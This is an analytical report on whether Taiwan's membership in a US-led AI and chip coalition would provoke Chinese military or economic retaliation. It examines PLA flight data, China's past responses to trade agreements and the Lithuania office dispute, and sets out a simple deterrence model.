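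Krach's 2020 visit is the most closely connected to Pax Silica, because he held the State Department post that the coalition's leader, Jacob Helberg, now holds under a slightly different title. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Assessing the Patterns of PLA Air Incursions into Taiwan’s ADIZ* (2021) explains that Krach went to a memorial service for Lee. Chinese fighters crossed the median line of the Strait, and a foreign ministry spokesman in Beijing denied that the line existed. Helberg would risk a similar response if he travelled to Taipei for a signing ceremony. Taiwan could avoid that particular trigger by signing in Washington, where AIT and TECRO already conclude agreements.

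Beijing also punishes other countries for contact with Taiwan. It put economic pressure on Lithuania after Lithuania and Taiwan agreed in 2021 to open representative offices. Lithuania kept its policy, and in June 2026 Beijing restored diplomatic relations with it at a junior level. That month Beijing also sanctioned New Zealand lawmakers for visiting Taiwan. Other members of a coalition that admitted Taiwan could expect some of the same pressure, though Beijing would find it harder to single out one government among twenty-five.

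### The unannounced drills of November 2026

China neither named its largest deployment of 2026 nor gave a reason for it. In *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026), a senior Taiwanese security official said that China had massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the western Pacific in early November. They practised attacks on other countries' forces and on cities, including Taiwan's. The official said the naval deployment was larger than that of Justice Mission 2025. Beijing called its aircraft carrier's part in the operation routine and said it was not directed at any country.

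Analysts disagree about whether China's military surge was one exercise. Morris, M’Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*, describe it as one of the PLA's largest exercises in the Indo-Pacific. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks it more likely that several separate operations overlapped. If Yang is right, looking for a single trigger makes little sense.

Taiwanese officials thought China wanted to pressure governments before the November summits. A foreign intelligence source told Lee and Blanchard that staying silent let Beijing do this without a diplomatic backlash. A Chinese military textbook that CSIS quotes recommends using exercises to create this kind of uncertainty, so that an opponent cannot tell routine training from the start of an attack. The drills began well before ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, so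 they were not a reaction to the signing.

### Did the visits provoke the exercises or excuse them?

If official contact provokes Beijing, Washington and Taipei can prevent some of the military pressure by avoiding such contact. They gain little from this restraint if Beijing only uses contact as an excuse for things it already planned to do.

The Arms Control Association's *China Reacts Aggressively to Pelosi's Taiwan Visit* leans towards the view that the visit provoked China. In its account, Chinese leaders took the visit as an official American endorsement of greater autonomy for Taiwan, whether or not they understood that a president does not control the speaker of the House. The Taiwan specialist Bonnie Glaser told GZERO Media in *As China aims to change Taiwan’s status quo, US does damage control* that Beijing meant to warn the United States and Taiwan not to cross its red lines. The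 Diplomat's *Are ADIZ Incursions China’s New Response to US Arms Sales to Taiwan?* (2022), written weeks before the visit, describes a spiral in which Beijing sees each American attempt to deter China as support for independence.

The Global Taiwan Institute argues instead that Beijing had long wanted to erase the median line and was waiting for an event prominent enough to justify doing so. If Pelosi had not visited, it says, Beijing would have chosen another occasion, such as Tsai's meeting with McCarthy or Lai's inauguration. FPRI similarly says that Beijing decided in the summer of 2020 to rely mainly on air power and used high-profile visits as pretexts.

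Some of the evidence from August 2022 supports this. Chinese officials had rejected the median line in 2020 and did so again in July 2022, before Pelosi set out. On 10 August, as the exercises ended, Beijing published a white paper on Taiwan that it had been preparing since before the visit. The paper dropped an earlier assurance that China would not station troops on the island after unification. If the flights had only been a punishment, they should have tailed off once Beijing had made its point.

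Beijing had known since the spring that Pelosi wanted to come, so the PLA had months to prepare a punishment in case she did. Advance planning therefore does not establish that the visit was merely an excuse. CSIS reads the moves before 2 August as an attempt to stop her from landing, which Beijing would have had little reason to do if it badly wanted a pretext.

Beijing also seems to adjust the strength of its response to each visit. The Diplomat's *Since the Pelosi Visit, China Has Created a New Normal* (2023) found that nine later congressional delegations drew much less threatening flights than Pelosi's visit had. When the governor of Indiana arrived on 21 August 2022, China's foreign ministry protested, but only five aircraft entered the ADIZ. Five days later, while a senator was in Taipei, 18 aircraft entered. The November 2026 drills also count against the view that Beijing uses such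 contacts as pretexts, because it ran a very large operation without offering any excuse.

China's response depends on more than the US official's rank. Newt Gingrich visited Taiwan as speaker in 1997, and China held no comparable exercise. Gingrich had gone to Beijing first, and he belonged to the party opposed to the president, so his trip looked less like official policy. China's military was also much weaker then.

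The two explanations are compatible if they account for different things. Visits and speeches explain when many of the exercises began, often to within a few days, but they poorly explain why the PLA kept its gains afterwards. On this reading, admitting Taiwan to an AI coalition could bring forward a step that the PLA already wanted to take, and that step would then be permanent. Keeping Taiwan out would remove one occasion for the step but would not change the PLA's plans.

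### What the flight counts show

Several researchers have compared Chinese military flights with political events to see whether the events provoke the flights. A 2021 Global Taiwan Institute article examined the incursions that Taiwan's defence ministry began reporting in September 2020. It concluded that the drills during the Azar and Krach visits had set a standard response to high-level American visits, which continued after the US ambassador to Palau came to Taiwan. This is consistent with the visits provoking the flights, but a handful of visits is thin evidence. Taiwan's political calendar is so crowded that anyone looking for an event to explain a large flight will usually find one.

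The Diplomat's 2022 article offers a fairer test because it starts from the events, checking whether flights into the ADIZ followed each of 11 US arms sales to Taiwan since 2019. Flights followed only the latest sale, in July 2022, when ten aircraft entered the zone after Washington announced $108 million in spare parts and support for tanks and other vehicles. Earlier sales of Harpoon anti-ship missiles and mobile rocket launchers, which matter far more in a war, had drawn only condemnation and sanctions on American companies. The article attributes the change to the general worsening of US-China relations after Russia invaded Ukraine. With flights after only one of the 11 sales, this explanation is little more than a guess.

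China's own explanations are also unreliable. In the first four days of October 2021, the PLA made 149 flights into Taiwan's ADIZ, and Beijing blamed American arms sales and warships. The Diplomat's *Explaining the PLA’s Record-Setting Air Incursions Into Taiwan’s ADIZ* (2021) found no correlation between incursions and arms sales. There may be a link to American legislation on Taiwan, since CSIS's *2022 in ADIZ Violations* matches some of the large incursions in 2022 to such legislation.

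Tang's *Less Politics, More Military*, which compares every January from 2021 to 2025, provides the strongest evidence against the view that political events trigger PLA flights. In January 2025, Lai avoided provocative language in his two main speeches and there was no major dispute, yet 248 aircraft crossed the median line, compared with 72 a year earlier. Crossings rose from 22 to 31 even over the Lunar New Year holiday, when the PLA normally rests. Tang concludes that training now drives the flights more than politics does.

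In his figures for 2021 and 2022, he probably counted flights into the ADIZ rather than crossings. He reports 73 crossings in January 2021 and 141 in January 2022, but the Global Taiwan Institute says that no aircraft crossed between September 2020 and May 2022. The rise from 2024 to 2025 does not depend on these earlier figures. The Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan’s Airspace 2024* also attributes part of the previous year's increase to changes in PLA training.

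CFR's *China's Recent ADIZ Violations Have Changed the Status Quo* sorts PLA flights into routine ones, which accustom everyone to the PLA's presence; assertive ones, which wear down Taiwan's air force; and reactionary ones, which express anger at an event. As routine flights increase, reactions become harder to pick out. Rapp-Hooper (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a House committee that China used to apply pressure in isolated bursts after particular provocations. She said there were 30 flights in 2016 and more than 1,700 in 2023.

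PLA flights around Taiwan fell in 2026, which one would not expect from Tang's argument. The Taipei Times (2026) reported 46.5 per cent fewer flights in January and February than a year earlier. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell 2026) records 190 flights in February and 294 in November, the highest month of the year but still 27 per cent below November 2025. Politics seems to have affected the number of flights on particular days. The PLA averaged only four aircraft a day from 14 to 20 November, around the APEC summit in Shenzhen where Trump met Xi, and sent none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections.

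Beijing can therefore reduce the flights when it wants calm, even if training sets their usual level, which makes a quiet week hard to interpret. RAND's *Managing Escalation While Competing Effectively in the Indo-Pacific* found that how much an American action worries China does not directly predict how aggressively China responds in the near term, because China may use economic or political measures instead. So an absence of flights after Taiwan joined an AI coalition would not show that Beijing was unconcerned.

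### The hard case: December 2025

China began its Justice Mission 2025 exercise on 29 December 2025, 17 days after the first Pax Silica summit. Its forces practised blockading Taiwan's main ports and fired rockets into the surrounding waters, and Taiwan counted 130 Chinese aircraft on the first day. Two other disputes were under way at the same time, so the exercise may not have been a response to AI cooperation.

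The first was with Japan. On 7 November its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition under which Japan may use force. Beijing warned its citizens against travelling to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. The Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #11* (2025) reported PLA activity around Taiwan after her remarks. Beijing had thus already responded to Takaichi militarily and economically weeks before the exercise.

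The second event was Washington's announcement of a record $11 billion arms package on 17 December. China sanctioned 20 American defence companies and ten executives on 26 December, and the exercise started three days later. Of the three events, this is the most likely trigger because of its timing and the size of the package. Arms sales had seldom prompted flights before 2022, but those sales were smaller.

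The PLA may also have been due to hold another exercise. In 2024 it followed Joint Sword-2024A with Joint Sword-2024B. The name of April's exercise, Strait Thunder-2025A, implied that a second would follow before the end of the year, but none had by late December. Someone who thinks China uses such events as pretexts could argue that the arms package affected only which week the exercise took place.

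Pax Silica is the least likely cause of the exercise. Taiwan attended the summit as a guest and signed nothing, and Beijing announced no penalty for its attendance comparable to those over Takaichi's remarks and the arms sale. According to the Taiwan Security Monitor, posters issued by PLA-affiliated channels during the exercise depicted how China would punish supporters of independence, why it had the right to, and why resistance was futile. Those themes fit a dispute over weapons or foreign intervention much better than a meeting about supply chains.

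Later events are consistent with this. Taiwan endorsed the coalition's principles in January 2026, and flights the following month fell to their lowest level of the year to that point. China also held no named exercise after the second summit in June. But Taiwan has never signed the Declaration alongside other governments, so what happened in December 2025 and the quiet months afterward can't show how Beijing would respond if Taiwan did.

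## How has China answered trade and technology agreements with Taiwan?

Beijing protested at every stage of the trade agreement that the United States negotiated with Taiwan in 2022 and 2023, and again over a tariff deal in January 2026, but it seldom followed with a penalty that anyone can tie to the deals themselves. By contrast, Lithuania's exports to China almost stopped after it let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese" in 2021. Signing an AI declaration would partly resemble both cases.

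### The standard objection

Chinese officials respond to such agreements with a stock sentence. In August 2023, when President Biden signed a law implementing the trade agreement with Taiwan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated it in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US’s Signing into Law* (2023), which says China opposes official interaction of any form between Taiwan and countries that have diplomatic relations with Beijing, including "any agreement with implication of sovereignty or of official nature".

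An agreement is official if governments make it, and it implies sovereignty if its wording or form treats Taiwan as a state. English versions of China's objection differ on whether an agreement must meet both conditions. On 16 January 2026, a Chinese ministry spokesman objected to Taiwan's new tariff deal with the US. LaPresse's *Taiwan trade agreement with the US strong opposition from China* (2026) reports that he opposed agreements that imply sovereignty *and* are official, while Zhao (2026) uses "or" in *China opposes diplomatic partners signing any agreement of sovereign implication*. The usual Chinese sentence uses "and", so the difference comes from translation and is probably insignificant.

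AIT and TECRO, two nominally private offices, signed the 2023 agreement so that Washington could treat it as unofficial. Beijing objected anyway, though a strict reading of the "and" in its objection might exempt such an agreement. If Taiwan signed an AI declaration through the same offices, that would help Washington keep to its own one-China policy but would not satisfy China.

Beijing has implied that Taiwan can take part in international economic cooperation if Beijing thinks the one-China principle is respected. In August 2022 a spokesman called the principle the "prerequisite" for taking part, according to the state newspaper China Daily. Beijing evidently thought this condition was met in 2013, when New Zealand and Singapore each signed a binding free-trade agreement with Taiwan and Beijing did little more than remind them of the principle. Both agreements used the name "separate customs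 territory", under which Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization. Taiwan's president at the time, Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang, accepted a loose understanding with Beijing that there is one China. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), in office since 2016, does not, so Beijing might now reject a text that it would have tolerated then.

The stock sentence does not mention defence. In the 2023 remarks, the ministry accused Washington of breaking its commitment to keep relations unofficial and of sending "a wrong message" to supporters of independence. These complaints are about Taiwan's status and what Taipei might be encouraged to do, so they are poor evidence that Chinese leaders thought the United States had become more likely to fight.

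### The trade initiative of 2022 and 2023

In May 2022 the Biden administration launched an economic framework for the Indo-Pacific that left Taiwan out. On 1 June it announced separate talks with Taiwan, called the US–Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade. China's commerce ministry asked Washington to handle economic ties with the island "prudently", Taiwan News reported. The foreign ministry was harsher. Its spokesman warned Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party against seeking independence with American support, saying "the higher they jump, the more devastating the fall will be" (China Daily, 2022).

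Nine days after the launch of the trade initiative, China announced that it would stop importing Taiwanese grouper, a farmed fish, saying that inspectors had found banned chemicals. China had already stopped buying Taiwanese pineapples and two other fruits on similar grounds in 2021, before the initiative existed, so the timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. In mid-August, Washington and Taipei said that formal negotiations would begin in the autumn. The exercises that followed Nancy Pelosi's visit had ended only a week before, so nobody can separate a reaction to the talks from the pressure already under way.

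The first agreement is a clearer example of China's response. It covered customs procedures, regulation, small businesses and corruption, and did not cut tariffs. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US' 'trade initiative' with Taiwan island* (2023) reports that China's foreign ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" when negotiators finished the text in May 2023. The ministry warned Washington again on 1 June, when the agreement was signed, according to DW. It then lodged "stern representations", a formal protest, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023). Business Today's *China urges US to stop official interactions of any form with Taiwan* (2023) adds that Beijing wanted Washington to revoke both the agreement and the initiative. China's commerce ministry also complained that the United States had sent government officials to the ceremony, according to China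 Daily.

A week later, on 8 June, 37 Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone. But they may have been responding to the American and Canadian warships that had sailed through the Strait on 3 June, and flights on that scale were no longer rare. Other events that month suggest that China was not retaliating. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, visited Beijing and met Xi on 19 June, and the next day China began buying Taiwanese sugar apples again.

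Beijing protested again in August, when Biden signed the implementing law. Within two weeks it held air and sea drills and banned Taiwanese mangoes, but it presented the drills as a response to Vice President Lai Ching-te's stops in the United States.

In April 2023, before the agreement's text was finished, China's commerce ministry also opened an investigation into Taiwan's restrictions on mainland goods. In December, three weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, Beijing used the findings to withdraw tariff cuts on 12 Taiwanese petrochemical products. The investigation began too early to be a response to the signing, and the timing of its end fits the election better. But it does show that Beijing can punish Taiwan through trade without disrupting its trade with the United States.

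### Taiwan's first months in Pax Silica

Beijing's most direct comment on Taiwan and the coalition came on 24 December 2025, twelve days after the first summit. A reporter asked the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body that deals with the island, about Taiwan's attendance. The spokesperson, Peng Qing'en, opposed the United States "providing a stage" for supporters of independence, in the Taiwan Security Monitor's translation. He accused President Lai of selling off Taiwan's industries in return for outside support. Xinhua's report was headlined *Lai Ching-te criticized for selling out Taiwan's competitive industries* (2025). Peng announced no measures. The military exercise that began five days later was more likely a response to other events, above all a record American arms package.

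January 2026 offers an unusually close comparison, because Washington and Taipei concluded two things within a fortnight.

Beijing objected to the 15 January tariff deal the next day. China's embassy in Washington also called on the United States to revoke the deal and said the US would bear the consequences, according to Taiwan News. Taipei replied that the agreement did not concern any third party. On 21 January, China's Taiwan Affairs Office called the deal a "letter of capitulation" to American economic bullying, as translated by the Taiwan Security Monitor.

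On 27 January, AIT and TECRO signed the joint statement endorsing the principles of Pax Silica. They promised to deepen cooperation "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories", Focus Taiwan reported. The accompanying talks also covered the protection of undersea cables and low-orbit satellites, the Taipei Times reported. Taiwan wants such satellites as a backup in case China cuts its cables during an attack.

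Beijing said little. Neither the transcript that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on 28 January nor its transcript for 29 January mentions Taiwan or Pax Silica, although the second includes a question about Nvidia's AI chips. On 5 February a reporter asked the Taiwan Affairs Office about a press conference that Lai had given on the talks. The spokesman attacked the tariff deal as a "list of tributes", but the report of the answer in *Mainland spokesman* (Li, 2026) does not mention Pax Silica.

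Beijing may have been concerned despite its public silence. The ministry mostly comments when a reporter asks, and its transcripts would not include a private protest. But Beijing had responded publicly within a day over tariffs. It may have cared less about a statement of principles, or it may have seen the statement as part of a deal it had already condemned.

No one has linked any Chinese penalty to the statement. Chinese military flights around Taiwan fell from 270 in January to 173 in March, according to *Strait Snapshot, July 2026 Update* (Connell and Walberg, 2026). On 4 February, Xi told Trump by phone to handle arms sales prudently. The same day, China's culture ministry said that Shanghai residents could soon visit two of Taiwan's outlying islands again, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor. Beijing was courting the Kuomintang that week and preparing to receive Trump in the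 spring, and either would have given it reason to overlook a minor provocation.

Taiwan's attendance at the second summit, on 25 and 26 June, seems to have drawn even less comment. The military activity that followed does not clearly show a delayed punishment. The PLA held three joint patrols in July, up from one in June, and 30 Chinese aircraft made a long-distance flight on 2 July, the largest single-day total of the month. But July's total of 260 flights was 53 per cent below that of July 2025, and Connell and Walberg describe a "sawtooth" pattern of rises and falls throughout the year.

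The more serious change that summer was at sea. Connell and Walberg (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, June 2026 Update*, report that on 1 June Chinese coast guard ships claimed law-enforcement powers about 50 nautical miles southeast of Taiwan's Orchid Island, the first such claim in the open Pacific. Tuckfield (2026), in *Strait Signal*, reports that Beijing created a domestic legal basis for the claim and that its ships reportedly inspected close to 200 vessels. The patrols began around the time of the summit, but more than three weeks before Taiwan's delegate arrived in Washington.

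### Beijing's answer to the coalition itself

A different part of the Chinese government, the foreign ministry, responded to the San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed without Taiwan on 15 November 2026. Asked the next day whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump, the ministry's Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive "small circles" in the field. She said of the meeting only that the two sides were in communication. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian's account of her answer does not mention Taiwan.

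State media followed her on 24 November, when Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* argued that excluding China would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of a market. The newspaper's shorter *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* repeated the argument the next day. Neither article mentions Taiwan, although its factories make most of the chips the declaration is meant to protect.

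The omission makes some sense, because Taiwan had not signed and mentioning it would have drawn attention to its importance. Beijing also leaves most complaints about the island's chip industry to its Taiwan Affairs Office. Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026) reports that on 4 November the office criticised Taipei for considering tighter controls on advanced chip exports. The office announced no retaliation.

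So far Beijing has objected to the coalition because it excludes China, and to Taiwan's part in it, which it says shows the DPP trading away industry for American support. If Taiwan signed an agreement to join the project, Beijing could raise both objections to the same document. China also restricts exports of rare earths, metals that chipmaking equipment needs. In October the Taiwan Affairs Office dismissed reports that TSMC was asking suppliers about alternatives and said that the controls "regulate" exports and do not "prohibit" them, according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026). Beijing could respond fairly discreetly by slowing export licences without announcing a sanction, though this could also hurt Chinese buyers of Taiwanese chips.

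### Lithuania and the word "Taiwanese"

Taiwan's offices in countries that recognise Beijing usually have "Taipei" in their names, which lets the host avoid suggesting that it is dealing with a state called Taiwan. In July 2021 Taiwan announced that its new office in Vilnius would be the "Taiwanese Representative Office in Lithuania". Lithuania was the first European country to allow "Taiwanese" in the name of such an office. It did not recognise Taiwan, sign a treaty with it or promise to help it in a war.

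China withdrew its ambassador in August and told Lithuania to withdraw its own. The office opened on 18 November, and three days later Beijing downgraded diplomatic relations. In early December, Lithuanian exporters found that China's customs system no longer listed their country, so they could not clear their goods. Beijing also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts in products they sold to China, which worried German manufacturers with factories in Lithuania. Beijing denied imposing a general ban.

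The European Commission took the case to the World Trade Organization in January 2022. It said, citing Chinese customs statistics, that Lithuania's exports to China were 91 per cent lower in December 2021 than a year earlier. Over the first ten months of 2022, they were 80 per cent lower than in the same months of 2021.

The damage to the Lithuanian economy was much smaller than those percentages suggest, because China had been buying only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports. China's pressure on multinationals was the greater threat, since Lithuanian factories sell far more to the rest of Europe. Taiwan offered a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit, and the European Union later adopted a law that lets it retaliate against economic coercion of a member. But the Commission suspended its WTO complaint in January 2024 and let it lapse a year later, so there was no ruling.

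Lithuania was divided over the office's name almost from the start. President Gitanas Nausėda said in January 2022 that the name had been a mistake, though opening the office had not. But the government kept its policy, and the rupture with China lasted about four and a half years, until the two countries resumed junior-level relations in June 2026.

Beijing had other grievances against Lithuania besides the office's name. In May 2021 Lithuania had left China's forum for Central and Eastern European countries, and its parliament had described China's treatment of the Uyghurs as genocide. China may have used the office as an occasion to punish Lithuania for all of these actions. It also had little to lose in a country of under three million people.

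### Which features bring punishment?

The table shows that the cases differ in several ways at once. It also includes Taiwan's September 2021 application to join the CPTPP, a trade agreement that then had 11 members. That application is the closest Taiwan has recently come to seeking a seat among many governments that recognise Beijing.

| Step | Name for Taiwan | Parties | Form | Chinese response |
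|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade agreements with New Zealand and Singapore, 2013 | Separate customs territory | Two in each | Binding | Reminders about one China |
| Office in Lithuania, 2021 | "Taiwanese" | Two | Permanent office | Downgraded relations, blocked trade |
| Application to the CPTPP, 2021 | Separate customs territory | Eleven members and Taiwan | Binding, if admitted | Protest, 24 aircraft the next day |
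| First US–Taiwan trade agreement, 2023 | "Taiwan", through AIT and TECRO | Two | Binding | Protests, demand to revoke it |
| Pax Silica joint statement, January 2026 | "Taiwan", through AIT and TECRO | Two | Non-binding | Criticism of the tariff deal instead |
| Pax Silica summits, 2025 and 2026 | Guest or non-signatory | Many | Attendance only | Verbal criticism in December 2025 |

Beijing's reaction to the 2023 trade agreement suggests that the name "Taiwan" does not by itself determine how China responds, although comparing Lithuania with New Zealand makes it look decisive. The agreement's official title refers to trade between the United States and "Taiwan", and Beijing protested but did not treat Washington as it had treated Vilnius. The word probably matters most in the name of a permanent institution. In September 2021 the Financial Times reported that Washington was considering letting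 Taiwan rename its office there to include "Taiwan". Washington did not make the change, so no one knows how Beijing would have reacted if a country it could not easily punish had taken the same step as Lithuania.

The seniority of the officials involved does not reliably predict how strongly China protests these agreements. An American under secretary of state and a Taiwanese minister led the talks in January 2026, yet the statement they produced drew less protest than the 2023 agreement, which the heads of two unofficial offices signed. Seniority seems to matter more for visits, where the official's presence is itself a political gesture.

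China has objected more strongly to binding agreements than to non-binding ones. It demanded that Washington revoke the trade agreement, its implementing law and the tariff deal, but apparently made no such demand about the Pax Silica statement, which sets out principles and so contains less to revoke. Yet China retaliated against Lithuania over a Taiwanese office that rested on no treaty, so keeping an agreement non-binding offers only limited protection.

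It is hardest to judge how much the number of governments matters, because Taiwan has never signed a Pax Silica document alongside the other members. Beijing told the CPTPP's members that it opposed Taiwan's joining any official agreement or organisation, and by the end of 2025 they had not opened accession talks with Taiwan. That suggests Beijing tries hardest to stop such a membership before it happens. Even attendance can annoy it. ABC News' *China warns of 'consequences' for Taiwan after Taipei envoys attend leaders summit* (2026) reported that Beijing gave this warning on 1 September 2026, after Taiwanese envoys attended a summit of Pacific leaders. Chinese officials were also there, which may have made Taiwan's presence harder to ignore. However, signing together with many other governments would give each signatory some protection.

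Beijing's complaints seem to change when security is involved. At a briefing on 8 July 2026, Taiwan Affairs Office spokesman Chen Binhua treated TSMC's investment in American factories as a betrayal by Taipei, accusing the DPP of offering it as a "token of allegiance" to Washington, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island's DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries* (2026). He was also asked about the director of AIT, who had said that Taiwan needed a "hornet's nest" of drones to deter an attack. Global Times' *Taiwan Affairs Office spokesperson criticizes Greene for contradicting Trump's stated position* (2026) reports his reply that such remarks could push US–China relations in a "highly dangerous direction". The January 2026 talks also covered drones but caused no comparable alarm, so the subject of drones alone does not explain the response. Chen may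 have been reacting to the stated aim of deterring an attack.

Who the partner is may matter as much as any of these factors. Britain signed a trade partnership with Taiwan in November 2023, and Canada signed an investment agreement the following month. China protested both agreements, but neither country suffered anything like Lithuania's customs blockade. Their size may have deterred Beijing, or Beijing may have been satisfied that both had acted through representative offices with conventional names.

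With half a dozen cases and at least as many possible explanations, no one can isolate a single cause. Governments also chose which steps to take and how. Washington kept its agreements with Taiwan bilateral and handled them through unofficial offices partly because it expected trouble otherwise, so Beijing's fairly mild responses were to steps already limited to avoid provoking it. 2026 was also a year of summits, when both leaders wanted calm. Still, the record shows that the United States can sign a binding economic agreement with Taiwan under a DPP government without incurring a penalty on the scale of the one China imposed on Lithuania.

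If Taiwan signed the original Pax Silica Declaration through AIT and TECRO, the 2023 trade agreement would be the best guide to Beijing's response. Beijing would probably protest, demand that Washington cancel the signature, and perhaps stop buying some Taiwanese product on health grounds. That precedent would be less reliable if the name "Taiwan" were added to a list of countries, and even less reliable if Taiwan signed the San Francisco Declaration, with its language about security and independence. Like the Vilnius office and unlike the trade agreements, a voting seat in a joint AGI body would be permanent, visible, and hard for Beijing to ignore.

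China might punish others besides the country that invited Taiwan. Beijing has found it easier to put pressure on Taiwanese farmers and small European exporters than on the United States. The coalition's smaller members would therefore have their own reasons to question whether Taiwan's membership was worth the risk of retaliation, and a government that objected on those grounds could keep Taiwan out without having a view on whether the United States should defend it.

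## Does ambiguity keep the peace, and would membership upset it?

China has not invaded Taiwan in the nearly 47 years since the American defence treaty lapsed, which defenders of strategic ambiguity count as a success. This is weak evidence for the policy, because for most of that time China could not have carried out an invasion, whatever it believed about the United States. David Sacks, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (not the investor of the same name who has advised President Trump on AI), told Pak (2026), in *David Sacks Interview*, that deterrence had worked "almost by default". Experts disagree about whether ambiguity is still the right policy now that China's forces are much stronger.

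Taiwan's membership of an AI project could matter to that disagreement in two ways. It might discourage an attack by making Beijing and Taipei think American intervention more likely, and it might also encourage one by making Beijing less content to leave Taiwan as it is.

### A model of dual deterrence

A simple model shows how the two effects trade off. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates.

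Let *p* be the chance of American intervention, as both Beijing and Taipei see it. Suppose Beijing would gain 30 from an attack if the United States stayed out, lose 70 if the United States intervened, and get 0 by waiting. The expected value of attacking is 30(1 − *p*) − 70*p*, or 30 − 100*p*. This is negative when *p* exceeds 0.30, so Beijing then waits.

Taipei faces the opposite problem. Suppose it would gain 20 from declaring independence if the United States then defended it, lose 80 if the United States did not, and get 0 by keeping the status quo. If *p* is the probability that the United States would defend it, the expected value of a declaration is 20*p* − 80(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 80. Taipei therefore holds back as long as *p* is below 0.80.

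Peace holds anywhere between 0.30 and 0.80, so Washington does not have to keep its intentions perfectly balanced, and small changes in what people believe about them do no harm.

Suppose *p* rises from 0.50 to 0.60 when Taiwan joins an AI project. Beijing's margin, the distance between *p* and the threshold at which it would attack, grows from 0.20 to 0.30. Taipei's margin shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20. Both governments still hold back, and Beijing has a stronger reason to do so than before.

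That result assumes waiting is still worth 0 to Beijing. If Chinese leaders believed membership made peaceful unification less likely, waiting would be worth less to them. If it were worth −10, attacking would be better than waiting whenever 30 − 100*p* is greater than −10, so the threshold would rise to 0.40.

| Case | *p* | Value of waiting to Beijing | Beijing's threshold | Beijing's margin | Taipei's margin |
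|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before membership | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Membership raises *p* only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Membership also makes waiting somewhat worse | 0.60 | −10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Membership makes waiting much worse | 0.60 | −20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Membership makes waiting worse but leaves *p* alone | 0.50 | −10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

At −10 the two effects cancel, and Beijing's margin is the same as before Taiwan joined. At −20 the margin is half what it was, so deterrence is weaker even though Beijing thinks intervention is more likely. In general, membership strengthens deterrence only if the rise in *p*, multiplied by 100, exceeds the fall in the value of waiting. The 100 is the difference for Beijing between an unopposed attack and an opposed one.

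The last row may best describe signing the Pax Silica Declaration. A signature hardly constrains the United States, so it would give Beijing little reason to expect intervention and would not deter it. It would still irritate Beijing, whose protests about trade agreements have concerned Taiwan's status. But the irritation might be small. Beijing said almost nothing in public when Taiwan endorsed the coalition's principles in January 2026, which suggests that the value of waiting would fall by much less than 10.

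### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is that American help may depend on who started the crisis. Suppose the chance of intervention is 0.90 if China attacks without provocation and 0.20 if Taipei declares independence first. The first number is far above the threshold for deterring Beijing, and the second is far below the threshold at which Taipei would risk a declaration. Washington could therefore strengthen its commitment against an unprovoked attack without tempting Taipei. On this view, membership would be safest if it raised only the first number. American officials could help ensure this by saying at the signing that they still opposed unilateral changes by either side.

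Conditions like these are hard to apply. Beijing describes many ordinary acts of Taiwan's government as steps towards independence, so in a crisis the two sides would probably disagree about which one had provoked the other.

The model also assumes that both governments share one estimate of *p*, but they may have only a vague range. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a formal study of American policy on Taiwan, analyzes that case. It uses "ambiguous" in the sense of Daniel Ellsberg, who showed that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. If the chance of American intervention could be anything from 0.20 to 0.90, a cautious planner in Beijing prepares for 0.90 and a cautious leader in Taipei for 0.20. The study finds that this kind of ambiguity deters better than either a firm commitment or neutrality.

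If that is right, membership would do the most harm by raising the bottom of the range, because Taipei would then feel sure of at least some help. A non-binding declaration is unlikely to do that. The result also depends on both governments assuming the worst. A Chinese leader who tends to hope for the best would plan for 0.20, and critics of ambiguity worry about this kind of leader.

Beijing also has options between waiting and attacking, such as a blockade or more coast guard pressure. The value of waiting could also fall for reasons unrelated to Taiwan's membership. If the United States and its partners were close to building AGI together, Chinese leaders might fear delay whether or not Taiwan had a vote in the project. The calculation should include only the additional loss caused by Taiwan's membership.

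### The case for clarity

*Strategic clarity* means saying openly that the United States would defend Taiwan. Sacks and Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued for it in 2020. The American Conservative's *'Strategic Clarity' on Taiwan Is Clearly Mad* (2020), a hostile reply, quotes their proposal for Washington to state explicitly that it "would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan".

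Their argument starts from how much China has changed. Sacks told Pak that ambiguity was enough to deter a country that was weak, averse to risk and eager for American investment. He now sees a government that has militarised the South China Sea, fought a deadly border clash with India and helped Russia in Ukraine. American intelligence agencies believe Xi Jinping wants his forces to be able to take Taiwan by 2027. Sacks fears that once Xi has a credible military option, ambiguity will let him persuade himself that the United States would stay out.

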